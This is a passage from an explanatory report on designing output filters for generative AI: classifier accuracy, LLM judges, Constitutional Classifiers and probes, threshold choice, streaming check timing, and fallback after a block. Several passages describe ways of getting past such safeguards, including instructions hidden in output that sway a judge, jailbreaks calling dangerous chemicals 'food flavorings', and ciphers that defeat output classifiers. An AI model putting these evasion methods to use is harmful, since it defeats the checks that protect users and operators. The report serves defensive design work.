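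Relabeling helped most, cutting the false-block rate by 7.3 percentage points and catching 17 more of the hard images. The cut-and-paste images, which OpenAI designed for small offensive areas, helped catch 10 more. They didn't change the catch rate on images from the early trial, presumably because few of those had such areas. Checking three crops of each image caught only one more hard image with the baseline classifier but nine more with the final one, so checking more of the picture helped little until the classifier could recognize what was there.

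Lowering the threshold can raise the catch rate without improving the classifier, so OpenAI also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen racy image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. On the early-trial images, it rose from 63.7% to 85.1%, so the classifier became better at separating the two. On a red-teaming set, it rose only from 98.4% to 98.8%, so a builder who tested on that set alone would have seen little reason to improve the classifier.

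OpenAI gives no false-block rates for the early-trial images or the hard ones. The figures for the main test set are identical before and after the change to three crops, although taking the highest of three scores can raise a picture's score but not lower it. This may be because the pictures in that set are square, which would make all three crops the same. An operator who copies the method should measure how many acceptable wide pictures it blocks.

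### A language model as judge

An operator with no training data can give a general language model the rule and the output and ask whether the output breaks the rule. The model can apply a long rule with many exceptions, and the operator can change the rule just by editing the prompt.

The developers of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for questions about British government services, chose this approach, according to *Output guardrails* (2024). Red-teaming had found problems they didn't think they could fix by rewording the main model's prompt. They considered calling a judge separately for each part of the rule, which is more transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive. They also considered training a classifier, which would have needed a large set of examples. With a deadline for a live pilot approaching, they settled on a single call to GPT-4o after each answer. They accepted that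 one prompt covering the whole rule was harder to inspect and might fail because of its complexity.

A judge can give different verdicts on identical replies, as Larsen's did in some cases. The output is also part of the judge's prompt, so instructions hidden in the output may affect the verdict.

Sharma and colleagues compared trained classifiers with three versions of a prompted judge. One judge received only a description of the task, another reasoned before answering, and a third received 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreak attempts, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run than the judges, which used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic was testing its own product, on a narrow subject for which it had generated plenty of training data. Even so, the result suggests that a judge is most useful at the start, and that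 an operator with enough traffic should eventually train a classifier.

### Turning a written rule into training data

Real examples of prohibited content may be rare, dangerous or illegal to collect. Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models write the examples from the constitution:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category in the constitution, both prohibited and permitted.
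2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
5. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques.
6. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless requests and answers, and trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

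When the rule changes, Anthropic can edit the constitution and run the process again. But people may not notice a gap in the constitution, because the training data will have the same gap. Synthetic requests can also differ from what people type, so the builder still needs real traffic to measure false blocks.

Anthropic designed the first prototype to put resistance to attack ahead of almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. The new classifiers, using a constitution on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

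The 0.38% is how much the classifiers increased the refusal rate. In the original paper, Sharma and colleagues tested 5,000 random conversations and reported an "absolute" increase over the model without classifiers, which is about 19 additional refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also calls the figure an increase, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls it the old system's refusal rate.

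### Probes and the two-stage filter

While a language model reads and writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, which the software normally discards. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. This is still a hard filter because the probe only reads the activations, and ordinary code enforces the verdict.

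Operators who rent a model through an interface usually can't read its activations, and a probe trained on one model won't work on another. In Anthropic's tests, a probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that averaging the activations over a whole prompt works badly for long inputs, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average. A moving average of the scores, which gives most weight to the latest tokens, solved much of this problem.

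The 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers uses a probe as the first of two stages. The probe scores every exchange during generation. If the score is high, a stronger classifier reads the user's request together with the model's reply. The software then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the reply if the result is above the threshold. The first stage can raise many false alarms without disrupting users, because an alarm leads only to a second check. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

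A classifier that reads both the request and the reply can catch attacks that the older system missed. Attackers had persuaded models to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the older output classifier let these replies through because it didn't have the request as input.

The cost of a two-stage filter is easy to estimate:

cost = cost of stage 1 + (share sent on × cost of stage 2)

In an intermediate version, the first stage was a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the cost of running the strong classifier on everything. With a nearly free first stage and 5.5% of traffic sent on, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues' measurements agree with this estimate:

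| System | Added compute (first system = 100) | Share of production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a strong one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and strong classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

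The compute column is relative to the first filter, so the final filter uses 3.5% as much compute as the first. Anthropic estimates that the final filter uses roughly 1% as much compute as the language model itself for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The second stage accounts for only part of the savings. Between the second and third rows, a newer classifier and faster software alone cut compute by about a factor of three.

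Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38%. In the newer paper's table, the older type of system refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop only about a third. The table is probably the closer comparison, since the 0.38% came from different rules and thresholds and a small sample. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

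The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than it looks in the table. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so even if the final system were no better, testers would find one or none almost half the time. The main weakness of any two-stage filter is that the second stage only checks what the first flags, so the strong classifier can't catch an attack that the probe misses.

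### When most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 100 are prohibited. Its filter has a catch rate (r) of 95% and a false-block rate (f) of 0.1%. It catches 95 prohibited outputs and misses 5. It also blocks 0.1% of the 999,900 permitted outputs, or about 1,000. Of the 1,095 blocks, only 95 are right, which is 8.7%. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are prohibited:

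share of blocks that are right = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The filter is still useful, because it cuts the prohibited outputs that reach users from 100 to 5 and withholds only one permitted output in a thousand. But an operator who treats every block as evidence against the user will be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

Improving the catch rate hardly changes this. Even a filter that caught all 100 prohibited outputs would be right in only 9.1% of its blocks. The false-block rate matters much more:

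| False-block rate | Permitted outputs blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

Where prohibited content is more common, a larger share of the same filter's blocks are correct. If 1% of the million outputs were prohibited, about 91% of the blocks would be right. This is one reason results from a test set full of prohibited examples are a poor guide to everyday use. DALL·E 3's classifier had a false-block rate of 10.4% on its main test set. At that rate it would block more than 100,000 acceptable pictures in a million, so the set presumably contains far more borderline pictures than ordinary traffic does.

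False blocks also add up across filters. A service with five filters, each with a false-block rate of 0.1%, will block up to 0.5% of its permitted outputs, or 5,000 in a million.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Take the same million outputs and suppose that the classifier has three possible thresholds. The low one catches 99% of prohibited outputs and blocks 1% of permitted ones, the middle one has the rates from the example (95% and 0.1%), and the high one catches 80% and blocks 0.01%. The table counts the total cost in units of one false block:

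| Threshold | Missed | Permitted but blocked | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad | 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9,999 | 10,009 | 10,099 | **19,999** |
| Middle | 5 | 1,000 | 1,050 | **1,500** | 51,000 |
| High | 20 | 100 | **300** | 2,100 | 200,100 |

Each threshold is the best choice in one of the three cases. A filter for mild swearing might belong in the first case and a filter for weapons instructions in the last. The ratios are guesses, but writing them down lets colleagues argue about them. The best threshold also often stays the same over a wide range of ratios.

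The table is needed because a score of 0.9 usually doesn't mean a 90% chance that the output is prohibited. Developers tend to train classifiers on data with a far larger share of prohibited examples than real traffic has. Suppose half the training examples were prohibited and the score was accurate for that set. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an output from that set is prohibited. In traffic with one prohibited output in 10,000, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.09%. Blocking such an output makes sense if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false block, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

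Many builders set a limit on false blocks instead of estimating costs. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within two limits. The false-refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The developers of GOV.UK Chat worried mainly about false blocks, which would have made the service less useful. They accepted that some inappropriate answers would get through because the pilot was closed to the general public.

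Anthropic made the opposite choice for its language model Claude Fable 5, launching it with classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests, including many that were almost certainly harmless. It judged that the model could give a malicious actor significant help toward a biological weapon, so a miss might be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while the classifier improved. A false block also did fairly little harm, because the user still got an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model.

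In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the less capable model. Users can now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare professionals can use it for more of their clinical work. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

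Raising the threshold alone would have reduced the number of blocks, but it would have let more dangerous content through. Retraining on a more precise rule can reduce false blocks without doing this. It is hard to tell from the 85% reduction whether that happened here, because the figure counts all biology blocks, justified or not. In the base-rate example, the filter could make 85% fewer blocks and still catch all 95 prohibited outputs, because 1,000 of its 1,095 blocks were mistakes. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research content, but it hasn't published a catch rate for either version.

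## Deciding when to check the output

Most chat services stream their replies, sending text to the screen while the model is still writing. How much prohibited text reaches a user therefore depends on when the filter runs as well as how accurate it is. An operator can check the complete reply before showing any of it, hold back a short buffer, score every token as it streams, or show the text immediately and withdraw it if a later check fails.

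### Four timings at 50 tokens a second

Take a model that writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, or 10 seconds in all. A prohibited passage begins at token 231, and the filter needs 17 tokens of it to recognize the problem. Leaving out the time that the check itself takes, the four timings compare as follows:

| When the check happens | Wait for the first words | What the user has received when the filter acts |
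|---|---|---|
| On the complete answer | 10 seconds | Nothing |
| On each buffer of 50 tokens | 1 second | 200 harmless tokens |
| On every token | 0.02 seconds | 230 harmless tokens and 16 from the passage |
| In the background, after display | 0.02 seconds | 230 harmless tokens and up to about 250 from the passage |

The last row assumes that the verdict arrives up to 1,000 characters late, the limit Microsoft gives for one of its services. That is roughly 250 English tokens, or 5 seconds of text.

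The buffer works well here partly by luck. If the passage began at token 241, the fifth buffer would contain only 10 tokens of it, and the filter would release them before blocking the sixth. A filter that scores every token can avoid this by releasing each token only after it has scored the next 20. The first words then appear after about 0.4 seconds, and the user receives none of the passage, no matter where the passage begins.

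People read about four words a second, so a model generating 50 tokens a second writes nearly ten times as fast as they read. They will notice the delay from a one-second buffer at the start, but hardly notice it after that. If the operator holds back the whole answer, the wait grows with its length, and an 8,000-token report would leave the screen empty for 160 seconds. But if the reply goes to another program that needs all of it anyway, the operator might as well check the complete output.

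### Judging a reply from its beginning

A filter that acts before the reply is finished has to estimate the probability that the complete reply will be prohibited from only the part written so far, the prefix. If 100 replies to similar requests all open with the same sentence about heating a liquid in a flask, and 30 of them go on to give prohibited instructions, no classifier can separate the 30 from the 70 by that sentence. The best score it can give each reply is 0.3. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would block all 100, 70 of them wrongly, and one with a threshold of 0.5 would let all 100 continue. The scores move toward 0 or 1 only as the replies diverge.

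A classifier trained only on complete replies may score fragments unreliably. The simplest remedy is to cut the training replies off at many points and give each fragment the label of the whole reply. The sentence about the flask would then appear 30 times as prohibited and 70 times as permitted, and the classifier would learn to score it near 0.3.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a more careful method for finding the token at which a reply becomes unsafe. For each prefix of an unsafe training reply, several language models write continuations, and a classifier judges the complete replies. The prefix becomes a candidate if at least 85% of these replies are judged unsafe or "controversial", the team's label for content that some operators would allow. But language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way,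 so another model reads the prefix alone and decides whether it is already unsafe. The boundary is the first token that both tests flag. In training, the tokens before it are labeled safe, and the tokens from there on get the label of the whole reply.

This trains the streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, to react once the text has gone wrong rather than predict trouble far ahead. It is slightly less accurate than the version that reads complete replies. On English replies, the largest streaming model has an average F1 score of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for its full-reply counterpart. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct.

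A streaming filter also has many chances to raise a false alarm. In its tests of such filters, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless tokens, with each error independent of the others, it would stop 4.9% of harmless 500-token replies. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only if it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, which removes isolated errors. This rule helps less with a harmless sentence that looks unsafe, because neighboring tokens share almost all of their context and the classifier will tend to misjudge them together.

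Waiting for the complete reply removes the uncertainty about how it will continue, but some errors remain. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the classifiers built by Sharma and colleagues, and the most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier. Checking the complete reply helps little if the classifier can't decode it.

### How late the flag comes

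To measure the delay, the Qwen team had people mark the first sentence that made each of 813 replies unsafe or controversial. In 86.0% of the replies, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in the marked sentence. A sentence may be 30 tokens long, so a flag in the right sentence can still come after the damaging words.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measures the delay in tokens, using 813 unsafe replies from the Qwen team's public test data. With false alarms limited to 5%, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of the unsafe replies, with a median delay of 7 tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, the median delay rose to 17 tokens, and only 43.3% of the flags were exact hits, far below the Qwen team's 86.0%, probably because the threshold was stricter. At 50 tokens a second, the two delays are 0.14 and 0.34 seconds.

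The paper's own method, ToRA, was quicker, with median delays of 5 and 8.3 tokens. According to the paper, part of the difference may come from the decision rules, since ToRA needs only one token above its threshold. The ranking also depends on the test, since a third method, SingProbe, separated safe from unsafe replies better than either on a second benchmark.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be too high for many services. Cunningham and colleagues' final two-stage filter refused only 0.05% of production traffic. The rise from 7 to 17 tokens suggests that an operator who wants so few false blocks should expect a delay longer than 17 tokens. A median also doesn't measure the slowest cases, so a builder sizing a buffer should ask for the 90th or 95th percentile.

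Reasoning models write long, informal working notes before they answer, and unsafe content is harder to detect in these notes. In 569 samples that included them, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time, a delay of up to 2.6 seconds at the same speed. A service that keeps the notes hidden can check them before the user receives anything.

The harm done by a short delay in stopping the output depends on the content. The first 17 tokens (about 13 words) of instructions for making a weapon are of little use, so a filter that scores every token and stops the stream will probably prevent most of the harm. But a slur, a phone number or a false accusation against a named person can fit in 13 words, so the operator needs a buffer to catch these. If the filter is checking for a list of forbidden names, the buffer only has to be as long as the longest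 name.

### The time the check itself takes

How much a check delays the reply depends on how the builder schedules it. *SentGuard* (2026) tests a classifier that takes 36 milliseconds per call and reads chunks of about 10 tokens. A single call at the end of the reply adds 36 milliseconds. If the model waits for the verdict after each chunk, a reply of 16 chunks is delayed by 576 milliseconds. If the model writes the next chunk while the classifier checks the previous one, the total delay is again 36 milliseconds, because only the final call delays the reply.

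This works as long as the classifier finishes checking each chunk before the model has written the next one. At 160 tokens a second, the highest speed in the test, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a 10-token chunk, which gives the classifier enough time. However, the figures are for the whole reply. At 50 tokens a second, a user would still wait about 0.24 seconds for the first chunk to be written and checked.

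Scoring every token adds more delay. With *ADTGuard* (2026), another streaming filter, a 1,024-token reply took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, or 12.36% longer. The test ran one request at a time on one graphics processor, so the delay may differ on a busy server.

A classifier built for complete replies reprocesses all the earlier text each time it checks a growing reply. If it checks a 500-token reply every 50 tokens, it processes 50 tokens, then 100, and so on up to 500, for a total of 2,750. Doubling the length of the reply almost quadruples that total. Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token only once, and in the Qwen team's test its running time grew nearly in proportion to the length of the reply.

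The builder also has to decide what happens if a check doesn't finish. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, completes a request without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The application can detect this only by checking the filter results for an error message. An operator that needs every reply to be filtered should therefore have its own code withhold any reply with this error.

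### How an interface reports a stop

When a filter stops a reply partway through, the developer's application needs a signal that distinguishes the stop from a normal ending, or it may present a partial answer as a complete one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a streaming classifier stops Claude, the reply's stop_reason field is set to "refusal", and the reply contains whatever text the model had already produced. A second field, stop_details, gives the policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation.

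According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the stop reason for a streamed response arrives only in an event near the end. An application that displays text as it comes in will already have shown the partial answer, and then has to remove it or mark it as incomplete. The response also has HTTP 200, the status code for success, so an operator who monitors only error rates won't notice the filter's refusals. When the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text, so a developer who wants to count both kinds has to detect them separately.

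Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two streaming modes for Azure OpenAI. In the default mode, the service buffers text, checks it, and then releases or blocks the chunk. If the filter blocks a chunk, the stream ends with a finish_reason of "content_filter". The user may already have received earlier chunks, all of which passed the filter, and the customer still pays for the tokens generated up to that point.

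The other mode, Asynchronous Filter, sends each token as soon as it is generated and runs the filter in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees that it will signal the violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In one of Microsoft's sample exchanges, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service streams them until the filter detects protected material. By then, the service has already sent the entire flagged span of 991 characters.

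The application has to remove that text from the screen. The service regularly reports how many characters the filter has checked, so a cautious developer could display only the text up to that point, but this would bring back much of the delay that the mode is meant to avoid. If the filter flags protected material after the service has sent it, the customer may also lose coverage under Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims. Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

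Amazon's Bedrock service has the same two modes, with buffering as the default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. This is presumably because a program can replace a phone number with asterisks only before sending the text.

### Erasing an answer already on the screen

DeepSeek's chat service is the best-known example of late withdrawal. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the service began displaying an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and replaced it with an apology. The service also gave the German broadcaster DW an answer about Taiwan's legal status and deleted it seconds later.

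In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services and recorded what each service sent to the user's computer (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They asked each question in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and repeated every question five times. On DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, a blocked answer sometimes appeared briefly before an error message replaced it. When DeepSeek or Qwen blocked an answer in this way, the text that had already reached the user's computer was, on average, almost as long as a normal answer. Baidu's service sent the complete answer, but the web page hid most of it.

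The services may work differently now, but any system that withdraws text after displaying it gives the user a chance to read it, take a screenshot or save the incoming data. The deletion also shows which text the operator wanted to suppress. Withdrawal may be enough for mild profanity, but not for a home address or working malicious code.

Ablove and colleagues found that the services that blocked questions before generating an answer did so almost every time. Output blocks were erratic, and only 29 of the 349 output-blocked queries were blocked in all five runs. But DeepSeek consistently blocked its answers to "Who is the leader of China?", where almost any correct answer has to include Xi Jinping's name.

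### Pictures and previews

The choice between buffering and streaming doesn't normally arise for image models, because they work on the whole picture at every step and no part is finished before the rest. The user has to wait for the last step anyway, so checking the finished picture adds only the check's own running time.

If the service shows previews while the model is working, a preview can reveal prohibited content well before the final check. In the nine-step example from *InGuard*, the predicted picture was already recognizable after three or four steps. The operator therefore has to check each preview before showing it. This requires a classifier tested on blurred and half-formed pictures, since one trained only on finished images may misjudge them. If the operator has no such classifier, a progress bar is safer than a preview. A reliable early check could also save computation by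 stopping a prohibited picture before the remaining steps.

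## Choosing what happens after a block

A block leaves the user's request unanswered, so the operator has to decide in advance what the program will do next. The options, from least to most effort, are to stop with a message, regenerate with nothing changed, regenerate while steering the model away from the blocked content, have the model rewrite its output, or pass the request to another model. The best choice depends mostly on whether the block was caused by chance, by a prompt that made blocked content more likely, or by the request itself.

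### Stopping with a message

Stopping takes no further computation, and the user gets the message at once. It suits requests that plainly ask for prohibited content, since the operator gains little by letting the model try again. It also suits content so harmful that letting it through once is worse than losing many acceptable answers, because each new attempt gives the filter another chance to miss it. However, stopping leaves users whose output was acceptable without an answer, and where prohibited content is rare, they may be the great majority of those blocked.

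If the service stops after a block and shows only a vague apology, many users will try again, which generates a new output. A builder who wants to limit attempts has to count the ones that users start as well as the program's own.

Some operators go further and suspend the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds. If the customer sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access. Acting on a pattern of activity makes sense because a single block is weak evidence against a user, and OpenAI expects to flag some legitimate security research.

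### Drawing again unchanged

The simplest way to regenerate is to send the model the same prompt again with a new random seed. This requires one more generation and one more check, so a user waiting for a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second waits another 10 seconds. Operators who rent a model through an interface can use this method because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Regenerating suits harmless prompts whose output was blocked by chance, if the program changes the seed and, for text, keeps the temperature above 0. Even then, some prompts keep failing, as in the 16-seed test by Friedrich and colleagues.

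Retrying an unchanged request is a poor choice when the request itself caused the block. Anthropic warns in *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use the Claude models, that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. Its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and a retry doesn't change any of it. Developers with separate input and output checks should therefore record which one caused the block, and regenerate only after an output block.

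### Steering the second draw

If the operator controls the image model's sampler, it can make the second draw less likely to fail than the first. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3, for harmless prompts such as the picnic that sometimes came out racy:

1. The racy-image classifier scores a finished picture and flags it.
2. The service submits the same prompt to DALL·E 3 again, with a special flag set.
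3. The flag switches on a different sampling process, which uses the classifier during generation to move the picture away from anything that might trigger it.
4. The classifier checks the new picture, as it checks every output image.

The third step is a version of classifier guidance, a method that researchers first used to push pictures toward a chosen class, such as "dog". In a common form of diffusion, the step-by-step removal of noise that DALL·E 3 uses, the network predicts the mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler draws that picture at random from around the mean, with variance Σ. Guidance moves the mean before the sampler draws:

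guided μ = μ + s × Σ × ∇ log p(dog | x)

Here x is the current noisy picture, p(dog | x) is the classifier's probability that it shows a dog, and s sets the strength of the push. The gradient, ∇, measures how much a small increase in each number in the picture would raise the logarithm of that probability. To push the picture away from a class, the builder reverses the sign:

guided μ = μ − s × Σ × ∇ log p(racy | x)

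OpenAI describes its algorithm only in words, so its formula may differ in detail. Suppose one number in the picture has a predicted mean of 0.50, Σ is 0.01, s is 10, and the gradient for this number is 2. The guided mean is then 0.50 − 10 × 0.01 × 2, or 0.30. If a patch of grass has no effect on the classifier, its gradient is zero and its mean stays the same. The sampler therefore mainly changes the parts of the picture that raise the racy score, though later steps may adjust the rest to fit.

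The reversed formula gives the weakest push when a strong one is most needed. Most classifiers of this kind turn a raw score z into a probability p with the logistic function, so the gradient of log p is (1 − p) × ∇z. When the classifier gives a 99% probability that the picture is racy, 1 − p is only 0.01. The builder can push toward "acceptable" instead by adding the gradient of log(1 − p), which is −p × ∇z. This push has the same direction as the reversed formula's, but at 99% it is 99 times as strong.

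Guidance also needs a classifier that works on half-finished pictures. A builder can train one on noisy images, or apply an ordinary classifier to the network's running prediction of the finished picture. The software must run the classifier and calculate the gradient at every guided step, so generating an image with guidance takes more computation than generating one without it. An operator who rents an image model usually can't do any of this.

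The greatest risk comes from using the same classifier to guide the sampler and check the result. Small changes to an image can lower the classifier's score without making the image acceptable, so a guided image may pass when it should be blocked. Using a separately trained classifier for the final check would reduce this risk. Guiding the sampler too strongly can also spoil the image, and OpenAI planned further experiments with its thresholds to avoid losing quality.

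The published evidence for the method is thin. OpenAI reports that the rate on its adversarial prompts dropped to 0.7%, but doesn't report the starting rate or any test of this step alone. The launched version also had other changes, including a longer blocklist, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the guided redraw. OpenAI also used output classifiers to score its evaluations. If the steering classifier was among them, pictures it wrongly passed would have counted as successes.

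OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its developer interface on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI says a later system, ChatGPT Images 2.5, uses a reasoning monitor to check the final image against the content policy and block it if it breaks the rules.

### Asking for a rewrite

With a language model, the program can send back the blocked draft with the reason for the block and ask for a version without the fault. This suits a useful answer with one removable defect, such as a letter that includes a stranger's phone number. The copyright filter by Zhang and colleagues works in a similar way. Besides writing a new answer, the model has to read about 500 extra tokens for a 500-token draft, so this method takes a little more computation than a plain redraw.

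The model might make only the smallest change that removes the stated fault. If the reason is "quotes more than 300 characters of a song", the model can swap a few words and produce a near-copy, much as models did when Ippolito and colleagues prevented exact copying. An instruction to summarize the song in the model's own words is safer because it describes an acceptable answer rather than the detector's limit.

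The blocked draft also becomes part of the model's input, so the model may continue in the same manner, and a filter that reads the whole input may flag the draft again. The program can avoid both problems by leaving out the draft and adding only the instruction to a fresh copy of the request, but then the good parts of the draft are lost too.

After a block, an image service can have a language model rewrite the prompt, for example by turning the description of Sarah into a close-up of a shocked woman in a winter coat. This can make a leaning prompt less likely to produce a blocked image, which a new seed can't do, but it can also add details the user didn't ask for, such as the coat. OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite prompts before generating the first image, and it warns that automatic changes may alter the meaning, carry biases and go against the user's preferences. These risks also apply to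 rewriting after a block. Early versions of OpenAI's rewriting sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human.

### Passing the request to another model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with an arrangement that sent requests on certain topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It has since extended the system to other models. For a developer who has switched fallback on, it works like this:

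1. A classifier declines the request, either before the model has written anything or partway through the reply, and reports a policy category such as "cyber".
2. The category determines what happens next. In the default mode, Anthropic chooses a less capable model for that category, or none, in which case the refusal stands. Developers can instead list up to three models of their own, chosen from a permitted set, and the service tries them in order.
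3. The chosen model receives the same request. It has its own safeguards, so it may decline as well.
4. The response names the model that answered. A marker in the reply records which model declined, which one took over, and the category.

Developers have to ask for fallback in each request, while Anthropic's own apps have it on by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the rules for users of the apps. For Claude Opus 5.5, they are:

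| Reason for the block | Model that takes over | Charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of leading language models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's private reasoning | None | Yes |

The case for fallback is that a weaker model's answer carries less risk in the field concerned, because it adds less to what malicious actors can already do. In its launch announcement, Anthropic argued that models of Fable 5's class could give such people help toward serious harm that they couldn't get from other sources, such as search engines. Fallback also means that a harmless user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, which Anthropic considers a far better experience than a refusal. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback.

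The system card for Fable 5 offers some support. It reports that the cyber classifiers detect cyber use effectively, so Fable 5 with fallback performs on cyber tasks much like Opus 4.8. The fallback removes Fable 5's extra ability but leaves whatever Opus 4.8 can do, so the arrangement is only as safe as Opus 4.8. This also explains why the routes differ by topic. Opus 5 sends some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but answers biology questions itself, because Anthropic doesn't think Opus 5 is capable enough at long research tasks to need the stricter safeguards.

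This argument doesn't apply to content that is equally harmful whichever model makes it, such as a nude picture of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. An image service could still fall back to a model that is less likely to produce nudity, but it would have to choose the model for that property and check the output again. Extracting a model's private reasoning may be similar, since a weaker model's reasoning can also help someone train a competing model. At first, when Anthropic suspected an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities, it sent the request to Opus 4.8. It now recommends no fallback for requests that try to extract the reasoning, and tells developers to change the prompt.

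Users get lower-quality responses when a system falls back to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks overall, but only 17.6% of those where its safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference doesn't reliably show how much quality is lost through fallback.

Fallback also needs spare capacity. If the second model is overloaded or over its rate limit, Anthropic's service returns the refusal and, where it can, suggests a model to try directly. An operator who plans only for normal traffic may therefore get refusals instead of fallback responses at busy times. Another common mistake is to set up fallback for the main request but not for the "try again" button or for calls an AI agent makes to its helpers.

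OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, by routing high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. Security professionals could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, which helps people whose legitimate work looks like misuse.

### Partial answers and later turns

When a classifier stops a streamed reply partway through, Anthropic's fallback model continues from the text already sent. When the reply isn't streamed, the service drops the partial text, and the fallback model starts over without seeing it. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it's probably because the user has already received part of a streamed answer. Starting over would either put a second beginning after that part or force the application to erase text from the screen. If the service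 hasn't sent anything yet, it can discard the partial text without the user noticing, and one model writes the whole answer.

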